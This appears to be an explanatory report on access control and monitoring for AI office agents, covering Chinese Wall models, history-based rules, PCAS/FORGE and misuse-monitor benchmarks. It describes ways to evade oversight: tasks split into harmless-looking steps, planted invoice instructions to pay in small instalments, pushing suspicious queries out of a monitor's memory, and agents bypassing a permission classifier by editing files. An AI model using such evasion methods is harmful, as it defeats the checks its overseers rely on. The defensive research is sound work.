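| A law firm's bill for a merger filing | Accounts staff |
| Repeated trips by two senior executives to one place, with a link to an outside company there | The executives and the company's lawyer |
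| A link between executives' travel and legal work on a merger | The executives and the company's lawyer |

The agent could go on booking flights and paying the law firm, which it couldn't do if the company blocked its access to every record that might help reveal the secret. A second program could compare each answer with the guide before the agent sent it. The company could also restrict what the agent can read based on what it has already read, so that it never had all the facts that together reveal the secret.

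The agent could also consult the guide itself, but Patil and colleagues' results suggest that only a capable model would benefit much from such a list.

The entries have to describe conclusions because there are too many combinations of records for anyone to review. If the office keeps 50 kinds of record, they form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and 230,300 groups of four. But a lawyer could probably list in an afternoon the kinds of conclusion that matter most, such as an acquisition, a round of redundancies or an employee's illness.

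The guide also needs protection, because a reader could learn from it which facts to combine. The Department of Defense does not authorise the public release of even its unclassified guides. If the office guide named the small city, anyone who persuaded the agent to reveal its instructions would learn about the acquisition. A more general entry would avoid this but cause more false alarms. For example, two executives who often visit the company's main customer would trigger it every month.

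Some combinations will arise that nobody foresaw. The government refers new ones to an official, and the office agent could likewise withhold its answer and ask the company's lawyer. But this works only if the agent detects that it has reached a sensitive conclusion. The models that Qiao and colleagues tested usually included the sensitive conclusion in their answers, so a company would be unwise to rely on the agent alone to flag one. A separate model could check each answer for conclusions that the task didn't require, though it might miss the same things.

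A label offers little protection when the pieces are already available outside the company. If a competitor can follow the company's aircraft on a public tracking site and read the law firm's filings, its own agent can connect the two. The office guide would still stop the company's agent from making that connection for the competitor or confirming a rumour.

The company should also avoid telling the agent to withhold anything that could form part of a mosaic, because that rule would justify refusing to say when the chief executive is free for lunch. A better rule would require the agent to record which conclusion it was protecting and which other records it thought someone might combine with the answer. A manager could then check the refusals and correct the guide. The agent would have to keep this explanation from the user, because saying "I can't discuss these trips while the merger is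 confidential" would reveal the merger.

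## Access rules that depend on what has already been read

Officials can classify a compilation under the executive order, but that decision alone doesn't stop anyone from retrieving its parts from a database one at a time. In the 1980s and 1990s, computer-security researchers looked for rules that software could enforce to restrict what people read next based on what they had already read.

### What exactly is secret

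Most of this research concerned military databases that hold data at several levels of secrecy. In 1989 Teresa Lunt, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, distinguished aggregation from inference. In aggregation, as she defined it, officials explicitly treat a collection as more secret than the items in it. Inference means that users deduce a secret from data they are allowed to see. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, uses her definition of aggregation.

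The standard example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone directory. An operator may give a caller one employee's number, but the complete directory is classified. Ana's salary is a case of inference, because nobody had ruled that the two averages were secret when combined.

Lunt argued that many apparent aggregation problems arise because designers label the wrong item. A list of employees and a list of salaries may each be harmless even though the link between them, which salary belongs to whom, is secret. If designers protect that link, they can release both lists and don't have to treat them as a secret collection that no user may ever obtain in full.

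A database can protect a combination of unclassified facts without recording past queries, as Garvey, Lunt and Stickel show in a 1991 workshop paper collected in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns 1993). In their example, one unclassified table lists each employee's number, name and address, and another lists the salaries, each with its own number. Only a secret third table matches employee numbers to salary numbers, so a user without access to it can't join a name to a salary. The same reasoning applies to weapons data. Lunt (1990) points out in *Research Directions in Database Security, II* that the number 17.3 is not secret in isolation but may be secret as the yield of a particular weapon.

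This design works only while nothing else connects the two open tables. If someone added the year of hiring to both, and only one employee was hired in 2019, a user could match that employee to their salary.

The directory is harder to fix because it is unclear which fact the agency wants to hide. Ashby and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including the total number of staff, the size of each department and the identity of people with special skills. If the secret is the size of departments, the agency could classify the department column and release the rest. If it is the total, hiding a column would not help, because every entry matters equally, as with the missile silos.

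An army's list of its units raises a similar difficulty. The combat units on the list reveal the army's fighting strength, but the communications units might reveal it too. Some researchers considered rules based on the size of a collection fundamentally unsound. Agencies used such rules anyway because their staff needed individual entries for daily work.

A simple way to enforce a size limit is to divide the data. Suppose a directory has 1,000 entries and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. The agency could divide it into ten blocks of 100 and let each user open only three. But Ashby and colleagues note that users would sometimes need entries in blocks they couldn't open. Four users with different blocks could also combine them to assemble the whole directory.

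### The Chinese Wall

A better-known rule came from finance, where an analyst who advises companies must not advise one of them while holding confidential information about a competitor. In the UK, stock exchange rules on this had the force of law. In 1989 Brewer and Nash turned the practice into a mathematical model in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*.

The model arranges information in three levels. An object is a file about a single company. All the objects about one company form a company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. Banks might be one class and oil companies another.

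Under the read rule, users may open an object if they have already opened something in the same company dataset, or if they have opened nothing in that conflict class. Write *x*(*o*) for the class of object *o* and *y*(*o*) for its company dataset. The system grants access to *o* only if, for every object *p* that the user has already opened,

*x*(*p*) ≠ *x*(*o*) or *y*(*p*) = *y*(*o*).

A new consultant can start with any company, because the list of opened objects is empty. The table follows one consultant through five requests.

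| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Bank A's expansion plans | Allow | She has read nothing yet |
| Read Bank B's expansion plans | Refuse | She has read a file on a competing bank |
| Read an oil company's accounts | Allow | She has read nothing about any other oil company |
| Read Bank A's list of loans | Allow | She has already opened Bank A's dataset |
| Add a note to Bank A's file | Refuse | She has read another company's confidential data |

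If she had asked for Bank B's plans first, she would have lost access to Bank A instead.

The last refusal comes from the write rule, which allows users to write to an object only if they may read it and have read no confidential data from any other company's dataset. Without this rule, two people who each obey the read rule could together breach the wall. Suppose John may read the files of Bank A and an oil company, and Jane those of Bank B and the same oil company. If John copies Bank A's plans into the oil company's file, Jane can read them there and will then have information about both banks.

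Analysts also need to compare companies, so Brewer and Nash let everyone read a separate dataset of information that has been sanitised to disguise which company it came from. They assume nobody can identify the company from the disguised figures. The tracker attacks on statistical databases show that such an assumption can easily fail.

The rules also affect how many analysts a firm needs. If a class contains five car makers, the firm needs at least five analysts to cover them all. Five may still be too few for its other clients, because if all five have chosen to read about the same oil company, none of them can take on another.

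At the time, military systems generally followed the Bell-LaPadula model, which gives every item a label and every person a clearance. Brewer and Nash argued that clearances alone don't contain enough information to enforce a Chinese Wall. Suppose a consultant has clearance for Bank A, and her manager wants her to take over Bank B from a sick colleague. The switch is safe only if she has never opened Bank A's files, and her clearance doesn't show whether she has.

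### Criticisms and repairs

*Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) argues that the write rule makes the model impractical. A consultant with one client can write only to that client's files, so she can't even post to a public bulletin board. Once she has read a second client's files, she can't write anything.

Sandhu traces the problem to Brewer and Nash's failure to distinguish people from the programs that work for them. A firm has to trust its consultants to keep secrets, because no computer can stop a dishonest one from telephoning a newspaper. Software can, however, stop a Trojan horse, a program that secretly copies data while doing its visible job. In the example above, John may not know that a program he is running has copied Bank A's plans.

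Sandhu therefore applies the write restriction to programs. John logs in under one identity to work on Bank A and under another to work on the oil company, and any program he starts can read and write only the files of the company he logged in for. He can serve both clients, but no program can carry data between them. The read rule still applies to him as a person, so he can't open Bank B's files under any identity. Sandhu also disputes the claim about Bell-LaPadula, and shows how to express the policy with labels that list the companies an object contains information about. A label may name Bank A and an oil company, but not two banks.

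Sandhu's repair does not solve the problem of the access history. Brewer and Nash's model keeps this history in a table with a row for every user and a column for every object, and entries are never removed. A firm could save space by storing, for each user, only the name of the company whose data they have read in each conflict-of-interest class. But the restrictions would still accumulate, and a consultant who read Bank A's plans ten years ago could not work for Bank B, even if the plans had long been public.

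Someone also has to define the conflict classes before anyone reads a file, and each company can belong to only one. Real competitors don't always fit into separate classes. A supermarket chain that sells petrol competes with both grocers and oil companies, although most grocers and oil companies don't compete with each other. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* reports that Lin found a major flaw in Brewer and Nash's proof in 1989, and it generalises their idea. Gupta, in *Chinese Wall Security Policy*, likewise considers the policy sound but the original model incorrect, and credits Lin with a 2003 model that satisfies the policy.

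The record covers only what a user has read on the system. An analyst who joins from Bank B starts with an empty record and could open Bank A's files on the first day, despite knowing Bank B's plans. A firm can ask new staff about previous clients and add the answers to the record, but it can't record what they hear from friends.

### Counting what each user has seen

The Chinese Wall allows one company per class and sets no limit on how much a user reads about it. *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) addresses data like the directory, where a small part is harmless but a large part is not. An administrator describes a protected set with a query, such as "the names of everyone in room 307 of building 1", and decides how many of its rows each user may see. The software keeps a count for each user. To save space, it stores the conditions of earlier queries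 instead of the rows they returned. From these conditions it can work out which rows a user has already received, so it counts each row only once.

The original version ignored queries that asked for too little to match the protected set on their own. *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, by Marks, Motro and Jajodia, explains how a user could combine such queries to learn protected information. In its example directory of ten people, a request for the names of everyone in building 1 returns Brown, Jones, Stevenson, Helmick and Sheets. This request doesn't count against the limit because it doesn't mention rooms. The user then asks who works in room 305 (Stevenson) and room 455 (Brown and Sheets), which doesn't count either because these are other rooms. A user who knows that 307 is the only other occupied room in the building can conclude that Jones and Helmick are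 in it. A tracker uses the same subtraction, but on totals instead of lists of names.

A user could also ask for everyone in building 1 and everyone in any room numbered 307, and look for names on both lists. To prevent both attacks, Marks and colleagues count any query that returns names and could include people in the protected set. The request for everyone in building 1 counts as two protected names, and the system refuses it if the limit is one. They prove that, under this rule, no combination of queries can get around the limit.

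This protection also restricts honest users, because an ordinary request for the building's staff list uses up their allowance for room 307. If the organisation has to publish that staff list, the limit on the room no longer works. In that case, Marks and colleagues recommend protecting room numbers throughout the building. A refusal can also leak information, as in query auditing, because it depends on how many people are actually in the room.

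The proof applies to exact conditions, such as "room = 307", on a single table that doesn't change. It doesn't cover what users learn elsewhere. The method also keeps a separate count for each user, so several people can still pool their answers, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Ashby and colleagues write that tracking everything a user has seen had long "seemed insurmountable", and this method made it manageable for only a narrow class of databases.

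### A wall for the office agent

The company could put its travel calendars, room bookings and legal invoices in one conflict class. At the start of a task, the agent could open any of them. Once it had read the legal invoices, the software would block its access to the other two for the rest of the task. The agent could not connect the merger filing with the trips, because it would never have both. Unlike a guide to sensitive conclusions, this rule works even if no model identifies the secret.

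It would also make the agent much less useful. If a manager asked it to check the law firm's bill and arrange a meeting between the firm and the chief executive, it could do only one of these tasks, because reading either the bill or the calendar would block access to the other. Even an ordinary trip often requires both a calendar and a room booking. The assistant that Qiao and colleagues describe needed several sources to write an expense report, so a wall between them would have prevented the report as well as the leak.

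The company would have to accept these failures even when it was not planning a deal. If it built the wall only when negotiations began, the sudden refusals would suggest to employees that something was going on. Allowing any two of the three sources would be more convenient, but the office guide already restricts what the agent may reveal from two of the three possible pairs.

Sanitised copies would let the agent do more of its work without crossing the wall. To pay an invoice, the agent needs the amount, the due date and the vendor's bank details, but not the line that mentions a merger filing. Software could remove that line and leave the rest outside the wall. This follows Lunt's advice to protect the sensitive item rather than everything around it. But her method of restricting access to the link works only if the link is stored as a record, like the table that matches names to salaries.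 No record in the office links the trips to the merger filing until the agent infers the connection. A sanitised invoice might also still reveal a merger if, for example, the law firm that sent it handles only mergers.

### Cleared memory and second agents

A wall also depends on whose reading history the system keeps, and Brewer and Nash insist that it be the human user's. If each program had its own history, one person could read about two competing banks by using two programs. An employee could do the same with the office agent by asking about the legal invoices in one session and the travel calendars in another. The company therefore needs a record of what the agent has told each employee, as well as what it has read in each session.

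Clearing an agent's memory can sometimes be a legitimate way to lift the wall's restrictions. Unlike a consultant, who can't forget Bank A's plans, an agent that restarts with an empty memory no longer has the invoice. The company could then safely let it read the calendars, provided that nothing from the invoice remains anywhere the new session can read and the user is allowed to know what both contain.

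But many agents save notes between sessions. If the agent writes "law firm billed for merger filing" in its notes, the next session can read this without opening the invoice, and the history will show only the calendar. A message to a second agent has the same effect. Jane learned Bank A's plans this way. To prevent this, a write rule should let a session that has read the invoices save notes only where sessions with access to the calendars can't read them.

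Sandhu's repair would let the company run one agent for invoices and another for travel, with no shared notes or messages, and an authorised person, such as the company's lawyer, could combine their answers. The separation suits AI agents because prompt injection can turn an agent into something like a Trojan horse, so the company can't rely on its discretion as it would on a consultant's. But the lawyer would then have to combine the answers, which is often the work the company wanted an agent to do.

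A single permanent history would be too strict for an agent that serves all 40 staff, because the first request about a legal invoice would block everyone's access to the calendars. Designers of history-based policies for AI agents therefore have to decide when a history ends and which sessions, agents and people share it.

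## Monitors and rules that judge an agent's whole sequence of actions

Once a company has decided which sessions and agents share a history, it needs a monitor that can stop the next action based on that history. The monitor can apply written rules, or it can be a language model that judges whether the history looks like misuse.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's actions one at a time and can stop the program before the next one. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, the policy must be a safety property. This means that the sequence of actions is enough to show whether a run complies, and that nothing bad happens at any point in a compliant run. If a trajectory *t* = *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₙ breaks such a policy Φ, there is a step *i* for which

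*a*₁…*a*ᵢ*u* ⊭ Φ for every possible continuation *u*.

The breach happens at a definite step, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. The monitor has to stop the agent before that step.

Schneider described the monitor as a security automaton, a machine that moves from one state to another as actions occur. For the invoice task, the state could be the total the agent has paid a vendor without approval. The total starts at $0 and rises to $4,500 after the first payment. The automaton has no move that takes the total past the $5,000 limit, so it stops the agent at the second payment. Access rules that depend on a user's history, such as the Chinese Wall, are also safety properties.

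Some sensible policies can't be enforced by a monitor that can only stop the agent. The company may want the agent to pay every genuine invoice eventually, but an agent that hasn't paid yet could still do so, so no step breaks the rule. With a deadline, the agent would break the rule at a definite moment, but stopping it wouldn't get the invoice paid. Other researchers later proved that monitors can enforce more policies if they may also insert or suppress actions. Such a monitor could pay the invoice itself. Rules that compare one run with another, such as the one for the scheduling assistant that must not reveal why its user is busy, are outside Schneider's class.

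The theorem applies to a policy that someone has already stated. The company can use it to establish that a monitor could enforce a limit of $5,000 or $50,000 per vendor, but not to decide which limit is sensible. The calendar task is even harder, because the agent works out that there will be an acquisition inside the model, without taking an action. A monitor that checks only tool calls can't detect that inference, so someone has to think of a substitute, such as "the agent has read both the travel calendars and the legal invoices".

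### Rules about what an action depends on

An ordinary log shows the order of events but not which events influenced which. Suppose one office agent reads the raw invoices and passes a summary to a second agent, which emails it to the auditor. The second agent's log doesn't include the invoices, while a combined log includes them along with everything else the first agent was doing for other people.

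Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, therefore record events as a graph. In their system, PCAS, each message, tool call and tool result is a point, and arrows lead to it from the events that informed it. When an agent proposes an action, PCAS takes four steps:

1. Software around the agent intercepts the action before it runs and passes it, with the agent's verified identity, to a reference monitor, a component that every action must go through.
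2. The monitor follows the arrows backwards and collects everything the action depends on, directly or indirectly, including events that involve other agents.
3. It checks the company's rules against this history. At least one rule must allow the action, and no rule may forbid it.
4. If the action passes, the system carries it out and adds the result to the graph. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, such as a missing approval, and can try again.

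The rules are written in a form of Datalog, a logic programming language. Two rules define dependence. An event *y* depends on *x* if an arrow runs from *x* to *y*. *y* also depends on *x* if *y* depends on some event *m* and an arrow runs from *x* to *m*. The second rule refers to itself, so it covers chains of any length. A company could forbid any email to an outsider that depends on raw invoice rows. This rule would stop the agent in Hossain and colleagues' example from sending report.csv to the auditor, even though the file name looks harmless.

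Palumbo and colleagues tested PCAS on simulated customer service, where an agent has to help a customer without breaking the company's policy. They selected six tasks and used models such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents passed 43 of 90 trials without PCAS and 84 of 90 with it. The researchers report this as a rise in compliance from 48% to 93%, but it is a success rate, because an agent could obey every rule and still fail the task. PCAS let no violations through, so the six remaining failures had other causes. An agent may, for example, fail to find a permitted alternative after a refusal.

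A later version of the paper, which renames the system FORGE, covers many more tasks and gives a better idea of the usual benefit. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed correctly, averaged over three models.

| Tasks | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, one attempt | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| Airline, four successes in four attempts | 58.0 | 67.3 |
| Retail, one attempt | 86.3 | 87.4 |
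| Retail, four successes in four attempts | 71.9 | 74.6 |

The gains come from the cases in which FORGE blocked at least one action, where the single-attempt success rate rose by 31.1 percentage points for the airline and 8.3 for the shop. In most cases it blocked nothing and made no real difference. The jump from 48% to 93% therefore applies to six tasks on which agents often went wrong, not to customer service in general.

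The same paper tests approvals in a system of five agents that look up drug labels for medical research. Each agent was supposed to get a supervisor's approval first. The agents made 40 unapproved look-ups in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and they still reached the correct conclusion every time with FORGE. It increased the average run from 59 seconds to 67, mainly because agents had to ask for approval after a refusal and try again. The median check took less than a thousandth of a second.

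The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the monitor. Code that opens its own network connection can bypass the monitor. In one of the tests, the monitor did not check the agent's final reply to the user, and in the payroll task the agent would reveal Ana's salary in that reply. The rule language also has no built-in way to represent time, so the company would have to use timestamps to program a 30-day limit on payments to a vendor.

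PCAS resembles query auditing because it checks each request against what came before, and it could also enforce a Chinese Wall. But Palumbo and colleagues started from attribute-based access control, in which permissions depend on facts about the user, the resource and the request.

### Labels that follow information

A simpler way to account for an agent's earlier actions is to label data. A label might name the people who may see the data or mark its source as untrusted. Whatever the agent produces inherits the labels of everything it has read.

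Suppose a vendor's invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay in instalments of $4,500. The invoice comes from outside the company, so the software labels it untrusted. Once the agent has read it, everything the agent does carries the same label. If the policy forbids payments based on untrusted material, the software refuses the instalments even if the agent tries to follow the instruction. But an agent has to read an invoice to pay it, so this policy would block legitimate payments too.

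Palumbo and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. They compared the labelling policy of FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues published in 2025, with a narrower policy of their own. The narrower policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target, such as a bank account, came from an acceptable source. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model. In every row of the table, it also had a basic defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

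| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| A list of tools chosen for the request | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| FIDES labels | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.3 |
| Checks on the request and target | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.2 |

Both policies FORGE enforced stopped nearly all attacks, but the labels also blocked most of the legitimate work. The narrower policy allowed almost twice as much of that work because it could approve a payment to an account the user had named, even after the agent had read text from an outsider.

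These results are weaker evidence about combinations of permitted steps. Palumbo and colleagues report that Progent, a system that restricts individual calls without regard to earlier ones, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 41% to 2%. So most of the attacks evidently involve at least one call that a good per-action check could refuse.

Labels also miss compilations. When software merges two labels, it normally keeps the restrictions of both and adds no new ones. If every employee may see the travel calendars and the room bookings, every employee may also see an answer that combines them, even if it reveals the acquisition. Someone has to add a rule for that combination, as officials do when they write a classification guide. The labels resemble the military ones in the Bell-LaPadula model, and FIDES draws on information-flow control, the branch of computer security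 that studies how such labels spread.

### The work of writing rules

Palumbo and colleagues wrote their rules with the help of an AI coding assistant and checked them by hand. PCAS does not translate a company's written policy into rules. If the company leaves out a rule, PCAS will enforce the incomplete policy.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a language model only to put the policy into a structured form, which an ordinary program then turns into access rules. The same structured input always gives the same rules, and each rule lists the policy sentences it came from. If one sentence lets doctors read patient records and another forbids it under the same conditions, the program reports an error. This method makes mistakes easier to trace, but it can't supply a rule that the company never wrote down.

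Another system, ShieldAgent, extracts rules from policy documents and recovered 90% of them on its own benchmark, according to Palumbo and colleagues. The extracted rules are a useful first draft, but a company that relied on them would have no protection where the missing 10% applied.

Software can also learn rules from past behaviour. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes AgentGuardian, which derives access rules from records of earlier runs. Such rules may cover attacks that nobody foresaw, but they lack the guarantees of fixed rules. They could also preserve bad habits. If managers have often told the office agent to split large bills, a system that learns from the agent's records may treat splitting as normal.

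Good rules still fail if some actions never reach the monitor. Tallam cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something bypassed the system's classifier because the agent made them by editing files. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore places labels and checks in the operating system, where they can also cover indirect routes, such as a script the agent writes and runs. Its designers identified 607 policies that an operating system could enforce, and proposed having an AI agent translate them into rules.

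### A memory for each user

Nobody can write a rule for every harmful plan, so a learned monitor, usually a language model, reads the record of the agent's actions and scores how suspicious it looks.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied users who spread a prohibited task over many separate conversations. In a real case they cite, fraudsters used a language model for each stage of applying for jobs under false identities. Many honest people ask for help with a cover letter or an interview question, so no single request revealed the scheme.

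Their tests required questions that a safe model refuses, a weak unrestricted model gets wrong and a strong unrestricted model can answer. About 1% of the questions they generated met all three conditions, which left 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. Splitting the biology questions into harmless-looking parts raised GPT-5's share of correct answers from 1.3% to about half.

Brown and colleagues then checked whether a monitor could tell parts of these questions from parts of similar but permitted ones. They measured this with AUC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 when it judged each part separately, and 0.76 after training on examples of the attack.

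Next they gave the monitor a memory. It scores each query and keeps the user's 30 most suspicious ones, however old. A language model reads these together and decides whether to block the user. If the monitor kept only the latest queries, a user could push the revealing ones out of its memory by asking harmless questions.

Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 queries. The memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the general-purpose Llama 3 70B made the decision, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard did. The more capable model gained more, as with Patil and colleagues' defenders.

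False alarms remained a serious problem. When the monitor with memory was set to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. Without the memory, this share fell from 16% to almost zero as harmful queries became rarer. The paper calls the share of flags that were wrong, 81% to 87% with the memory, a false-positive rate, but the share of innocent users who would be flagged is a different quantity and could be much smaller. The test also doesn't measure how long harmful activity would continue before a flag, because the monitor receives a finished history and returns a single verdict.

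The memory resembles the customer history that bank staff consult when they review an alert, and a user can evade it by using several accounts, as a smurf does. Brown and colleagues suggest that AI providers could adopt identity checks like those of banks, but they do not draw on the law against structuring. They drew most closely on systems that detect attacks on image recognition from a series of queries.

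### Monitors that follow a task as it unfolds

A sequential monitor gives a new score as each message arrives. In 2025 Chen and colleagues proposed inexpensive monitors of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They took harmful tasks from an existing safety test for agents and split them into steps that looked harmless. People then checked these steps. The agent tasks consist of 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. Chen and colleagues found that mixing unrelated harmless steps into a sequence made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

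They gave a monitor credit for any flag at or before the step that made the harmful goal achievable. A late flag earned no credit, but a monitor could earn credit on every harmful sequence by flagging it at the first message. In October 2026, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi reused the sequences in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* and asked for better-timed flags.

Their benchmark has about 6,200 records of agents at work. It includes 1,165 runs based on Chen and colleagues' sequences, another 582 in which harmless steps interrupt the harmful ones, and 2,828 based on AgentDojo's planted instructions. In the other 1,644, the agent starts a harmful task and then refuses to continue. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agents' messages and simulated their tools.

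### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag falls within what they call the harm window. The window opens at *E*, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. It closes at *O*exec, the tool call that carries out the overall goal. If *t*\* is the position of the first flag, the monitor should make

Pr(*E* ≤ *t*\* ≤ *O*exec | the run is harmful)

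as large as possible while flagging no more than 10% of harmless runs.

In one example, an agent helps a user steal passwords. It commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 would come too late, because nobody can undo the transfer. A flag at message 1 would also count as an error, even though the run turns out to be harmful.

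The case for penalising early flags is that they interrupt an agent that has not yet done anything wrong and give a reviewer little to confirm. When Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags, they often found only preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful. In the invoice task, a flag when the $18,000 bill arrived would be early, because the agent might still send the bill to a manager. If the company counted such a flag as a success, it would reward a monitor for flagging every large bill.

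But an early flag can prevent harm, and some flags in the benchmark were only one message early. A monitor that read the whole conversation often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it, which many companies would consider ideal. When Pramod and colleagues started the window four messages earlier, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they examined.

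The table shows their main results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. "Caught" is the percentage of harmful runs that the monitor flagged at any point, and "in time" is the percentage it first flagged within the window. A dash means no setting kept false alarms to 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: AUC | Caught | In time | Planted instructions: AUC | Caught | In time |
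|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4 | 33.4 | 0.921 | 81.5 | 62.4 |
| Whole history, judging the purpose of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6 | 16.6 | 0.521 | – | – |
| Whole history, judging the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3 | 43.3 | 0.985 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Suspicious extracts from the history | 0.953 | 93.2 | 49.5 | 0.990 | 99.5 | 90.0 |
| Chen and colleagues' basic prompt | 0.945 | 94.4 | 13.6 | 0.511 | – | – |
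| The same prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 0.958 | 94.9 | 26.1 | 0.585 | 22.0 | 0.0 |

Chen and colleagues' monitors, which judge what users and tools send to the agent and not what the agent does in response, recognised split tasks well but performed close to chance on planted instructions. The monitors that judged the agent's current action did well on both. However, even the best monitor flagged only about half of the split tasks at the right time, and nearly all the badly timed flags were early.

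A monitor that saw only the current message caught 78.4% of the split tasks. Many of those tasks must therefore contain a step that looks suspicious on its own, which makes the benchmark easier than the invoice task, where the fourth payment of $4,500 looks exactly like the first.

Giving a monitor more history does not necessarily help. The monitor with the best timing first picked out suspicious extracts and then judged only those. Pramod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were simply given more history missed the task, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

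The monitors also reacted to harmful topics even when the agent did nothing harmful. For most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of runs in which the agent refused as soon as it reached the harmful step. A monitor that judged the whole conversation typically gave the refusal a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for everyday use. If the office agent carried out 200 harmless tasks a day, a manager could have to review 20 of them. The results also somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold on the same runs they used to score it. When they chose it on separate runs, the share of split tasks flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

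The benchmark's timing depends on labels that language models assigned. Two models that labelled the same 40 runs agreed on the exact message in 67.5% of them. The main tests also do not include attackers who adapt to the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues cite a study of 12 published defences against attacks on language models, in which adaptive attackers got past every one more than 90% of the time.

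Like a bank's alert system, these monitors can raise only as many alarms as people have time to review. Pramod and colleagues took the idea of a fixed budget for false alarms from AI control, a field that studies how to use an AI system safely even if it tries to evade its overseers. Chen and colleagues' monitors resemble the threat monitoring that Schlörer proposed for databases in 1976, but they began with tests of harmful agents instead of database queries.

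### Limits on combining information

Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, lists seven requirements for authorization in systems with several agents. One is controlling aggregation inference, such as the office agent's discovery of the acquisition. Tallam credits PCAS with checking each retrieval and recording the whole workflow, but not with meeting this requirement. Another recent design uses cryptographic tokens to limit the authority one agent passes to another, and Tallam finds that it does not control aggregation either.

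PCAS could still enforce such a control if the company wrote a rule refusing any message that depends on both the travel calendars and the legal invoices, unless the recipient is an executive or the company's lawyer. The rule would work even if one agent read the calendars and another the invoices. But it would block far too much, because the graph treats everything a model writes as dependent on everything in its conversation so far. An agent that had read both sources could not even tell an employee when the chief executive was free for lunch.

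A learned monitor could read a message's contents and allow the one about lunch. But it would also need to recognise revealing answers, and it could not guarantee that it would catch them all. The company could use the written rule to flag messages for a closer look, then have the learned monitor or the lawyer decide whether to send them.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can serve several people and keeps one memory for all of them. Their rules stopped private facts in one person's conversation from reaching another person through that memory. A similar rule could control the notes that the office agent saves between sessions.

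*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns initial probabilities to the facts in an agent's record and uses Datalog rules to calculate how likely an output is to contain something sensitive. For example, if two documents each have an independent 10% chance of containing a secret, an answer based on both has a 19% chance of drawing on at least one secret. This would help a company that didn't know which of its documents were confidential. In the calendar task, the trips and the room bookings may contain no secrets individually, so this kind of calculation would give their combination a low score unless someone had written a rule that the two together are sensitive.
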